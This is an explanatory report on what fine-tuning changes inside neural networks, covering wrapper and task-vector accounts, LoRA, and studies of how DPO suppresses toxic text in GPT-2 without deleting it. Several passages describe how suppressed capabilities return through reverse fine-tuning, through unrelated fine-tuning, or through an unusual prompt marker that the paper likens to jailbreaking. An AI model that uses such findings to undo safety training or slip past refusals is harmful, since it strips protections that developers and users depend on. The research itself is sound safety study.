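# What fine-tuning does inside a neural network: wrappers, task vectors and input alignment

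## What fine-tuning changes in a network, and how the change is examined

Fine-tuning means training an already trained neural network further, on a smaller dataset or towards a reward. Developers of a large language model first train a network to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning then turns the base model into a more specialized model, such as an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests.

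It is easier to observe how fine-tuning changes a model's outputs than to establish whether it changes the mechanisms inside the network or only how the network uses them. A model that stops explaining how to make a poison may have lost the knowledge, or it may still compute the answer internally and suppress it, and its replies could look the same in both cases. The difference matters for safety because a little further training might bring back an ability that is only suppressed. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) examines whether fine-tuning yields entirely new capabilities or just modulates existing ones. It considers three possible outcomes for an unwanted capability: the model learns a minimal transformation of it (a negation, for example), loses it, or makes more use of some other capability instead.

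### The transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the model's layers as communicating through a residual stream: a running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

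h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the original token vector, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the outputs of layer k's attention heads and feed-forward layer. Because layers add to the stream, information stays there unless a later layer deletes it. So a late layer can change the model's answer while the result of an earlier computation remains in the stream, where a researcher can find it.

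An attention head moves information from one token position to another. At each position, the head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at the current position with the key at another position gives a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes and how it writes it. Elhage and colleagues point out that these two functions are separable. Fine-tuning could alter either one and leave the other alone.

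A circuit is a set of components (nodes) and connections between them (edges) that together produce a behaviour. One well-understood circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer transformer, continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, the model should predict C. An early attention head writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. At the second B, a later head matches B with that information, attends to the position of C and raises the probability of C as the next token.

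The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and work on each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write such a layer, leaving out constant terms, as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of K is a key. Its dot product with the input x measures how well the input matches a pattern, and f, commonly a function that sets negative numbers to zero, turns the match into a coefficient. The layer then adds up the rows of V, the values, each multiplied by its coefficient. (These keys are fixed weights, whereas an attention head computes its keys afresh from every text.)

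To see what the keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. Keys in lower layers mostly matched surface features, such as fragments ending in the word "substitutes", while keys in upper layers more often matched topics, such as television shows. The evidence on the values is weaker. A value's top predicted word agreed with the actual next word of its key's best-matching fragment in up to 3.5 per cent of cases in the upper layers, and almost never in the lower ones. The upper-layer figure is far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance, but it leaves most values unexplained. A typical input also activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68 per cent of examples the layer's top prediction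 differed from that of every single memory in it. The key-value reading is still used, for instance in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), but it gives little reason to expect that fine-tuning changes a fact by rewriting one entry.

### Kinds of fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies inputs x with target outputs y, and training adjusts the weights to maximise the sum of log P(y_t | x, y_<t), the log-probability of each target token given the input and the target tokens before it. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses.

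Preference training starts from comparisons between answers. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Naseem (2026) notes in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that this method improves surface behaviour but gives limited insight into whether a model has internalised the desired values or only imitates them.

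Reinforcement learning can also use a reward that a program computes, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The model then receives only a one or a zero for each complete solution. Developers often add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026, *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*). This penalty complicates comparisons of training methods, because if reinforcement learning changes a network only slightly, part of the reason may be that developers penalised larger changes.

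The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, also matters. Jain and colleagues study only fine-tuning with learning rates one to three orders of magnitude below the pre-training average. This is common practice, but their conclusions may not hold at higher rates.

### The change as a difference in weights

Whatever the training signal, the outcome has the same form:

new weights = base weights + difference, or W = W₀ + ΔW

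*Why Steering Works* (2026) writes several training methods in this way, with full fine-tuning as the case in which every parameter may change. The equation is true by definition for any two models of the same shape, so whether ΔW is small, concentrated in a few layers or reusable elsewhere has to be tested empirically.

One popular method restricts ΔW in advance. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the base weights and train a low-rank update, a weight change built as the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. For an input x the layer then computes

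h = W₀x + BAx

The number of rows in A, written r, is the rank of the update. With r = 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. The added term is then b multiplied by the number a · x, which measures how far the input x points along a. A higher rank adds more such pairs of rows and columns. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the model is exactly the base model at the first step.

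In GPT-3, a square matrix with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, but a rank-2 update to it can be specified with 49,152 numbers. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice even at this size. A low-rank change was therefore enough to learn the tasks they tried, but unrestricted fine-tuning need not produce one. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure. Results from LoRA-trained models therefore need separate confirmation before anyone applies them to fully fine-tuned ones.

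In a low-rank update, matrix A reads the layer's input and matrix B writes to its output, and the two contribute unequally. In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa several times and compared the resulting matrices. The B matrices were similar when only the random start varied, but different when the task varied. The A matrices depended on the random start and hardly at all on the task. Training only B, with A left at random values, worked about as well as training both, while training only A, with B left at random values, did much worse. Their explanation is that a fixed random B confines the layer's new output to a few arbitrary directions, whereas a fixed random A discards only part of an input that is usually redundant. This matters when inspecting a low-rank update, because the directions that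 A reads may be largely an accident of initialisation, even when the update performs its task well.

Researchers also choose which weights receive a low-rank update. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention weights. The AI company Thinking Machines reports in its *LoRA Primer* that attention-only updates do worse than updates to all weight matrices, even with the same number of trainable parameters, and that the feed-forward layers matter most. The primer also reports that low-rank updates match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at small ranks, which it attributes to how little capacity such training requires. *Structure Over Scale*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that a larger rank can even harm reinforcement learning, with performance collapsing irrecoverably above a threshold rank at moderate batch sizes.

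### Three accounts of the difference

On the first account, the wrapper account, fine-tuning adds a small, localised transformation g on top of a capability f. A capability here is a function from input to output that the model computes in some layer, whether or not the final answer shows it. The model used to output f(x) and now outputs g(f(x)). It still computes f, so removing the wrapper g should restore the old behaviour.

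According to the task vector account, the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning represents the behaviour it learned. Adding that difference to a model's weights should add the behaviour, and subtracting it should remove it.

The input alignment account places the change at the connection between a query and what the model already knows. Pre-training supplies the knowledge, and fine-tuning teaches the model to draw on it when a question arrives in a certain form. ("Alignment" here has nothing to do with human values.)

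These claims are about different things: a function the network computes, a direction in its weight space, and a link from queries to stored knowledge. More than one of them could be true of the same fine-tuned model.

The literature uses "task vector" for two things. In this report, it always means the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, a list with one number per parameter, or 175 billion numbers for GPT-3. Other papers use the term for an activation vector, called an in-context vector here, that researchers extract while a model processes a prompt containing a few worked examples of a task. Inserting this vector while the model processes another prompt can induce the same task. An in-context vector requires no training and has 12,288 numbers at a single position in GPT-3's residual stream.

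### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal activations. If a probe can still recover a result from a model that no longer outputs it, the information has survived fine-tuning. However, Barez and colleagues warn that later layers may never use what a probe finds, and that a sufficiently flexible probe can construct the property from unrelated signals or even noise. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and compare its accuracy with that of the probe trained on real ones. Another is to erase the direction the probe relies on and check whether the model's behaviour changes, although unchanged behaviour may only mean that the model also stores the information elsewhere. Low probe accuracy is ambiguous too, because the information may be present in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

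This limit matters for the wrapper account because Jain and colleagues define a capability by what a linear readout can recover at some layer. By that definition, a model can retain a capability that contributes nothing to its answers.

Pruning, or deleting parts of a network, can test whether removing a handful of neurons from a fine-tuned model restores the old behaviour, as it should if those neurons form a wrapper. But researchers pick the neurons by how much their removal helps on the old task, so the search is itself a mild form of fitting to that task. Researchers also use pruning to isolate circuits, by cutting every connection whose loss barely affects a behaviour. The circuit that remains depends on the order of the cuts and on how small an effect must be for a connection to be cut. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation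 in the behaviour. A circuit from the base model and one from its fine-tuned version can therefore differ because of the method used to find them.

Patching replaces an activation or weight in one run or model with the corresponding one from another and measures the effect on the output. For example, a researcher might run the fine-tuned model on a question, substitute the base model's activations at one layer, and see whether the base model's answer returns. Because patching intervenes on the network, it gives evidence about causes, which a probe alone cannot. But the evidence covers only the inputs and replacement values tested. A large effect shows that a component matters, but not how it works or what else contributes. If the effect is small, a redundant pathway may have compensated for the change.

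According to Barez and colleagues, methods that compare two models to find features present only in the fine-tuned one produce false positives, partly because fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature. Existing methods cannot distinguish a rotated old feature from a new one, so their results are weak evidence that fine-tuning has created new features.

Reverse fine-tuning takes a fine-tuned model and trains it again on data from its original task. Jain and colleagues, who proposed the method, argue that if the old behaviour returns within a few steps, fine-tuning did not meaningfully alter the capability behind it. To judge whether the return is fast, they train a control model on the same data, using one that never had the capability or that started from other weights. Even if the fine-tuned model recovers the behaviour clearly faster than the control learns it, its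 weights may only lie close to a solution, or keep useful parts of one, without the model still computing the old function.

Jain and colleagues ran several of these tools on the same models because each has known pitfalls. A probe and reverse fine-tuning can both succeed on a remnant of the old computation that plays no part in the model's current answers, so agreement between them doesn't show that the model still uses that computation. To find that out, researchers have to intervene on the computation by pruning or patching.

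## The wrapper account: a small transformation on top of an intact capability

Jain and colleagues developed the wrapper account using small transformers. Nobody can list everything a large language model can do, or everything it was trained on, so it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has removed a capability. A small model that has learned a handful of counting tasks is easier to study, because the experimenters know which capabilities it had before fine-tuning and can check each one afterwards.

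### Capabilities, relevance and wrappers

Their definition of a capability splits an input x into two parts. One part, x_i, identifies the capability to use, and the other, x_d, supplies the material to apply it to. In a request to count the a's in a string, the request is x_i and the string is x_d. A capability C corresponds to a function f_C from material to answers. A model M with L layers possesses C if, for every input with the right identifier, there is a layer l ≤ L at which

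Read_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)

Here Read_l is a linear layer that the experimenters train on pre-training data to read answers from the activations at layer l. The definition covers only a stated range of inputs. Jain and colleagues compare this with an 8-bit adder, which can add only numbers that fit into eight bits. They call the definition idealised and do not expect every capability of a real model to satisfy it exactly.

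They also define how relevant an old capability C is to a new task. Suppose that fine-tuning on a small dataset can turn f_C(x_d) into g(f_C(x_d)), or g∘f_C for short, and that this gives the right answer on every example in the dataset. C is strongly relevant if g∘f_C is also right on all other inputs of the new task, and only weakly relevant if it fails on some of them. Their example is continuing a film review in the same tone. Recognising sentiment is strongly relevant to this task. Spotting negative words is weakly relevant, since such words often appear in bad reviews but also occur in "definitely not bad".

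When the model had only a weakly relevant capability, the experimenters could often find neurons or layers in the latter half of the network that seemed to implement g, which they call a wrapper. They call the capability revived if the model performs its old task again after they remove the wrapper or train the model to forget it.

These definitions put no limit on the size of g, so almost any new behaviour could count as some g applied to some f. The account is informative only if experiments find that g is small and localised and that the network still computes f.

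### The counting task

Most of the experiments use a six-layer transformer with about three million parameters. Jain and colleagues trained it on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, which produces text by repeatedly replacing symbols according to fixed rules, choosing randomly among them. Each example begins with markers for the task and the letter it concerns, followed by the string and the answer. One of the five pre-training tasks was to count how often a letter (a, b or c) occurs in the last 40 positions. They then fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps to count only b.

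The experimenters constructed some of the fine-tuning strings so that b occurred exactly once more than a. If such a string has 9 a's and 10 b's, a model can get the correct answer, 10, by counting the a's and adding one. In the notation above, f counts the a's and g(n) = n + 1. On a string without this pattern, such as one with 9 a's and 14 b's, the same shortcut gives 10 instead of 14.

In pre-training, the probabilities of having to count a, b and c were 0.999, 0.001 and 0 in one condition, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 in another, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in a third. A model that often had to count b already has the strongly relevant capability, while one that seldom did has little to build on except its count of a, which is at best weakly relevant. The share of rigged strings in the fine-tuning data was 0, 50, 80 or 100 per cent. The main experiments used a medium learning rate (10⁻⁵) and a small one (10⁻⁶),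 described in the paper as a tenth and a hundredth of the average pre-training rate, and the appendix adds a large one (10⁻⁴).

The table gives the percentage of correct answers after 10,000 steps at the medium rate. Before fine-tuning, both models counted "a" almost perfectly. The model that had rarely seen requests for "b" counted "b" correctly 27.1 per cent of the time, and the other did so 99.9 per cent of the time.

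| Requests for b in pre-training | Rigged share of fine-tuning strings | Counts b, unrigged test strings | Counts b, rigged test strings | Counts a, unrigged test strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare (0.001) | 0% | 99.8 | 79.7 | 10.2 |
| Rare (0.001) | 50% | 98.1 | 99.7 | 11.6 |
| Rare (0.001) | 80% | 85.7 | 99.7 | 6.6 |
| Rare (0.001) | 100% | 0 | 100 | 17.5 |
| Common (0.3) | 0% | 100 | 95.4 | 97.5 |
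| Common (0.3) | 50% | 100 | 100 | 94.1 |
| Common (0.3) | 80% | 100 | 100 | 87.4 |
| Common (0.3) | 100% | 19.6 | 100 | 41.2 |

When every fine-tuning string was rigged and requests for b had been rare, the model was right on all rigged test strings and wrong on all the others, as one would expect if it were counting a and adding one. The model learned this shortcut more easily at the small learning rate. With 80 per cent of fine-tuning strings rigged, its accuracy was 99.7 per cent on rigged test strings and 8.9 per cent on unrigged ones.

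The model that could already count b mostly ignored the shortcut. Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to use a relevant ability if the model learned one in pre-training. But when all the training strings were rigged, even this model's accuracy on unrigged strings fell from 99.9 to 19.6 per cent. Its ability to count b therefore protected it only when some of the training data contradicted the shortcut.

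When b was rare, accuracy at counting a's also fell from 100 per cent to below 20 per cent in every condition. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy at a single moment in training cannot show whether a model has lost an ability. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that such drops often mean that a model has stopped applying its knowledge to the task rather than lost it.

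### Deleting the wrapper and reading what lies beneath

To look for a wrapper, Jain and colleagues computed the gradient of the fine-tuned model's loss on the old task. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss L by roughly −w · ∂L/∂w, so removing the weights with the largest product of value and gradient should reduce that loss most. They scored neurons, meaning rows of the weight matrices, in this way and deleted the highest-scoring ones in a single step.

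In models for which b had been rare, deleting 5 to 15 neurons (well under one per cent of the weights) after fine-tuning at a small learning rate restored good performance on counting a. Accuracy at counting b fell correspondingly, as expected if those neurons carried out the "add one" step. The result depended on the learning rate. At 10⁻⁴, a removable wrapper appeared only when every fine-tuning string was rigged. At 10⁻⁵, it also appeared when a smaller share was rigged, and at 10⁻⁶ it appeared regardless of the share.

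They also trained a linear probe on the output of each of the six layers to recover the number of a's. In most conditions, the probe was about as accurate at each layer as it was on the base model. Accuracy dropped at the medium learning rate when b had been rare, and it was higher when they had rigged more of the fine-tuning strings.

Rigged strings, however, are an easy test for the wrapper account. A model that answers with the number of a's plus one has to keep counting a's, so fine-tuning rewards the old capability. Adding one is also reversible, so a probe near the output could recover the count by relabelling each answer. Whether a capability survives is more informative when it doesn't help with the new task, and the drop in probe accuracy occurred under conditions closer to that.

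In an appendix experiment, Jain and colleagues trained models to give the number of b's when the input asked for the number of a's. Probes could still recover the number of a's in most conditions, again except at the medium learning rate when b was rare. The models also relearned the correct answers about as quickly as the ordinarily fine-tuned ones, and faster than a model trained from scratch. This is better evidence that a capability can outlast training against it, since the new task didn't require counting a's.

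In another variant, three different markers all meant "count". Pre-training used one of them, the general marker, with every letter and the other two only with a. After fine-tuning to count b with the general marker, the model failed to count a when given that marker. With either of the other two, it still counted a perfectly, provided requests for b had been common in pre-training. Even under the general marker, probes found the number of a's in the middle layers. The paper presents this as a small-scale version of jailbreaking, in which an unusual prompt gets a safety-trained model to do what it normally refuses to do.

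### Compiled transformers

A model trained on data may solve its task in ways the experimenters did not foresee, so Jain and colleagues also used Tracr, which translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. They compiled a program for counting a's into a three-layer model, then fine-tuned it to count b's. Because each layer has a single attention head with a known function, they could follow how fine-tuning changed each head's attention map, a grid of the weights that each token position gives to every other.

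In the compiled model, attention goes only to the a's. After fine-tuning on unrigged strings at a rate of 10⁻³, it still went to the a's, and the model counted b correctly only 27.2 per cent of the time. At 10⁻² the model began to attend to the b's, though it continued to attend to the a's as well, and it reached 98.8 per cent. When all the strings were rigged, attention stayed on the a's even at 10⁻², and accuracy was 98.3 per cent on rigged test strings but 0.2 per cent on the rest. (These rates are not comparable with those for the grammar-trained models, because the training algorithm was different.)

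The wrappers in these models could be extremely small. Deleting a single weight from a model fine-tuned on rigged strings improved its accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 per cent. The model still gave a range of answers afterwards, so the improvement did not come from repeating one common number.

Fine-tuning at the highest learning rate, 10⁻¹, removed the old capability, and retraining at 10⁻³ did not restore it. After fine-tuning at 10⁻², retraining at only 10⁻⁴ was enough to restore it.

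A second compiled program sorts the letters of a string in its first layer and reads off the fifth largest in its third. The experimenters fine-tuned this model to report a letter of a different rank, using unrigged strings. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, training changed only the reading step, and the model reached 91.1 per cent accuracy. At the three higher rates, training damaged the sorting. Accuracy was only 28.5 per cent at 10⁻³ and 52.6 per cent at 10⁻², but it was 99.3 per cent at 10⁻¹, presumably because the model had found another way to solve the task. Training could therefore reach at least two solutions, one of which reused the old computation, and the learning rate determined which one it reached.

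### Reverse fine-tuning

Jain and colleagues next took grammar-trained models that they had fine-tuned to count b and retrained them to count a. The control was a model that had learned to count b in pre-training, which they also fine-tuned to count a. Both kinds of model started out counting b, but only the first kind had counted a before.

When requests to count *b* had been common or moderately common in pre-training, the fine-tuned models could count *a* well again after 100 to 1,000 steps of retraining. When such requests had been rare, recovery took about 3,000 steps. The control reached perfect accuracy after 4,500 steps, and only at the larger of the two learning rates used in retraining. The fine-tuned models recovered at both rates.

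The models recovered between 4.5 and 45 times faster than the control when the strongly relevant capability was present, but only 1.5 times faster when it was absent, which is the condition in which the pruning experiments located wrappers. Models without that capability evidently keep something useful from their earlier training, but 3,000 steps is a long time to remove a transformation that deleting 15 neurons can undo.

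The authors take these results as a warning that a developer who fine-tunes a model on a superficially unrelated task may accidentally remove its safety wrapper. This warning goes beyond what they tested, since their retraining data came from the original task. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) supplies some of the missing evidence. In small networks whose weights the experimenters could interpret directly, an erased concept partly returned after fine-tuning on unrelated material. The weights moved almost exactly along the line between their erased and original values, which suggests that fine-tuning systematically reversed the erasure rather than randomly disturbing it.

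### Children's stories

Counting letters is far removed from ordinary language. To get closer to it, Jain and colleagues trained 91-million-parameter models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story comes with an instruction that lists features such as dialogue, foreshadowing or a twist. The experimenters then tried to remove the ability to write twists, using three kinds of fine-tuning data:

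- Filtering leaves out every story with a twist.
- Filtering with mix and match also replaces the word "foreshadowing" in the instructions with "twist", so that the model learns to answer a request for a twist with something else.
- Filtering with randomisation adds a request for a twist to stories that have none, so that the model learns to ignore the request.

Afterwards they retrained every model, including a control whose pre-training data had no twists, on stories that all had twists. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, which was right 92 per cent of the time on a test set, then classified each generated story as having a twist or not. The table gives the percentage classified as having one.

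| Fine-tuning before retraining | Learning rate | Step 0 | Step 30 | Step 300 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Medium | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering, randomisation | Medium | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Filtering, mix and match | Medium | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Filtering | Small | 69 | 88 | 75 | 94 |
| Filtering, randomisation | Small | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Filtering, mix and match | Small | 50 | 81 | 62 | 81 |
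| Control (no twists in pre-training) | – | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

All six fine-tuned models were ahead of the control after 30 steps and after 300. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up.

The models' different starting points weaken the comparison. The control's 12 per cent is a rough floor, since that model had never been trained on twists and the classifier makes some mistakes. Four of the six fine-tuned models started well above this floor, at 31 to 69 per cent. They were still writing twists, so their quick return to 80 or 90 per cent is weak evidence of hidden capabilities. Only the two models trained with randomisation allow a fair comparison, because they started level with the control. After 30 steps they had reached 56 and 44 per cent, while the control had reached 31.

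All but one of the percentages in the table match a whole number of sixteenths, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. If so, the gap between 44 and 31 per cent is a difference of two stories. The mix-and-match models' drop between steps 30 and 300, followed by a rise, also looks like noise.

Two other measurements do not depend on these small samples. During retraining, the fine-tuned models' loss on stories with twists fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached. Linear probes also detected twists almost as accurately from the fine-tuned models' activations as from the original model's, and clearly more accurately than from the control's, though they lost somewhat more accuracy at the medium learning rate. Jain and colleagues regard recognising twists as a necessary part of modelling such stories, but a model could do this and still have lost some of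 its ability to write them.

### Where wrappers form, and how long the old capability lasts

The experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's abstract, which states that fine-tuning typically adds a wrapper and rarely alters the capabilities beneath it. The clearest wrappers, which a few deletions could remove, appeared when the old capability was only weakly relevant and the learning rate was small. When a strongly relevant capability was available, the paper describes fine-tuning as amplifying its use and leaving the other capabilities largely alone. For example, a model that can already count b does not need an extra function g to count it more reliably.

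In an intermediate case, at 10⁻⁴, models with the strongly relevant capability did stop counting a. With no rigged strings, their accuracy fell from 99.9 to 14.7 per cent. The authors attribute this to an "inhibitor", a wrapper that blocks the old capability instead of transforming its result. Pruning only partly restored the capability, mainly in the models with the longest pre-training. The evidence for a removable wrapper is therefore weaker for inhibitors than for "add one", although an inhibitor is closer to what developers want from safety training.

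Later work helps explain why the learning rate matters so much. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pre-trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had, for example, six interchangeable expansions. They then fine-tuned the models on strings that used only three of the six. The models soon stopped producing the three deleted expansions. Yet replacing a permitted expansion earlier in the string with a deleted one hardly changed the models' internal representation, and they still predicted the next token well after contexts full of deleted expansions. Those predictions required the old rules, so they showed that the models could still use them, which a probe could not have established. The models lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

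Luo and colleagues trace the two speeds to two kinds of movement in the weights. Adam, the training algorithm they used, makes each step about as large as the learning rate η. If the steps keep pointing the same way, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their direction fluctuates at random, it moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance d is therefore

t ≈ d/η for a steady push, and t ≈ (d/η)² for random drift

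One proposed explanation is that a steady push suppresses the old behaviour, while random drift eventually degrades the underlying representations. Experiments at three learning rates were consistent with this. The time to suppress the behaviour scaled with 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time to lose the representations scaled with 1/η². Pulling the weights back towards their pre-trained values delayed or prevented the loss of representations without affecting the suppression.

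On this reasoning, cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes suppression take ten times as many steps, but makes the loss of representations take a hundred times as many. With a smaller rate, a developer who stops soon after the new behaviour appears is therefore more likely to leave the old capability in place, which fits Jain and colleagues' finding that capabilities survive better at small rates. The length of training also matters. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned at the pre-training rate, and the representations still outlasted the behaviour by a wide margin.

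The two studies are only partly comparable, because fine-tuning in the later one only narrowed what the model should produce and taught it nothing new. The later study also did not search for a small set of neurons responsible for the suppression, so it supports the claim that the old capability stays intact for a time, but not the claim that a localised wrapper covers it. The same order of events appeared in natural language when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on English alone after it had been pre-trained on English and French. The model stopped writing French long before 100 steps, and its representations of French deteriorated only after that point. In two code-writing models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, this separation appeared only in limited cases.

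### Whether the tools agree

Jain and colleagues respond to doubts about any single tool by pointing to the agreement between pruning, probes, attention maps and reverse fine-tuning. They also cite independent work on other tasks, including a study of how larger models track entities through a text.

The results from pruning, reverse fine-tuning and probing agree, but not equally well in every condition. Pruning gave its clearest results when b had been rare in pre-training, but in that condition reverse fine-tuning was slowest and probe accuracy dropped at the medium rate. When b had been common, recovery was fast and probes did well, but the evidence for a separate wrapper was weaker. Together, the three methods give much stronger evidence that old capabilities survive than that there is a small g on top of them.

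Slow recovery under reverse fine-tuning is also weak evidence that a capability has gone, because the speed of recovery depends on more than whether the capability survives. When Luo and colleagues retrained their models on the full grammar, in a test with a single random seed, models that had been fine-tuned for longer took longer to relearn it. This slowdown began while probes could still read the old structure almost perfectly. Continued fine-tuning was making the deleted expansions less and less probable, and retraining had to undo that first. For the simplest rules, retraining a fine-tuned model took longer than training a new one from scratch.

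Fast recovery can also mislead if the retraining data contain the answers, because the model may be learning them again. Jain and colleagues use their control model to account for this. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which tests methods for erasing concepts from language models, instead retrains on paragraphs that concern the erased concept but exclude direct answers to the test questions. If accuracy on those questions still rises, the paper concludes that the erasure suppressed the information without removing it.

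## Whether safety and preference training leaves old capabilities in place

Developers use preference and safety training to suppress behaviour that the base model learned in pre-training, so this training is a natural test of whether the wrapper account carries over from small controlled models to models trained on web text. If it does, the mechanisms behind the suppressed behaviour should remain, and a small, localised change should keep that behaviour out of the output.

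### Toxic text in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for this machinery in GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer language model that readily produces insults and obscenities when a prompt leads toward them. They first trained a probe that distinguished toxic online comments from harmless ones with 94 per cent accuracy. The probe's weights define a direction in the residual stream that tracks toxicity.

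They then searched the feed-forward layers for value vectors that point in the same direction. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, a neuron being one key together with its value. Leaving later layers aside, a neuron with value v and coefficient m multiplies the unnormalised probability of a word w by

exp(e_w · m v)

where e_w is the model's vector for that word. The values closest to the probe's direction favoured swear words, sexual terms or insults. One, for example, raised the probability of "delusional" and "hypocritical". To check that such vectors affect the output, Lee and colleagues subtracted one of them from the last layer while the model continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

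Next they trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no second model to score answers. For a prompt x with a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, training minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the original, σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and β scales the comparison. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred continuation and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the original model. After training on about 6,000 pairs, the toxicity score was 0.208, and the model predicted ordinary text only slightly worse than before.

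The toxic value vectors had hardly changed. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, exceeded 0.99 between the old and new versions of every parameter in the network. What had dropped was the activation of the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues compared the residual stream in the two models just before a feed-forward layer:

δ = x_DPO − x_original

This offset δ was fairly consistent across prompts that used to elicit toxic text, and it moved the stream out of the region where the toxic keys activate.

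The offset came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers, most of which had moved opposite to δ. GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative coefficient, which reverses the direction of the vector it multiplies, so the changes added up to a shift along δ.

Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the capability for toxic text without removing it, and they confirmed by direct intervention that the old vectors could still produce such text. This supports the first half of the wrapper account, that the old capability survives. Their results fit the second half less well, that the change sits in a few late components, because they found it spread across the layers. They suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model may explain this spread, since it favours many small changes over a few large ones. Jain and colleagues' counting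 models had no such penalty. Neither study varied the penalty while holding the rest fixed, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

The experiment's design may have made the results tidier than they would otherwise be. The experimenters generated the rejected continuations by steering GPT-2 with the same probe they used to find the toxic vectors, so the training data opposed toxicity largely along one direction. Human preferences would probably be less uniform.

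### From a few neurons to half of them

Avoiding a few toxic neurons accounted for only a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the training on GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. They found the 256 neurons whose values best matched a toxicity probe, then set each one's activation in the original model to its average after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quietening these neurons, this patch should have reproduced most of the improvement.

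| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Original with 256 toxic neurons patched | Original with all toxicity-reducing neurons patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

(The scores for GPT-2 differ from the earlier ones because the two teams used different toxicity classifiers.)

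The patch achieved 24 per cent of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5 per cent in Mistral and about 3 per cent or less in the other two models. To explain the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated how much DPO had changed each neuron's contribution along the toxicity direction. After DPO, between 52 and 58 per cent of all neurons contributed less in that direction, and the others contributed more. The fall in toxicity was the net effect of these changes.

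The neurons that reduced toxicity fall into four groups, by whether the value points towards or away from toxicity and whether the coefficient was positive or negative before training. As the last column shows, patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and slightly less in the other two. Patching also made the continuations match reference text slightly less closely.

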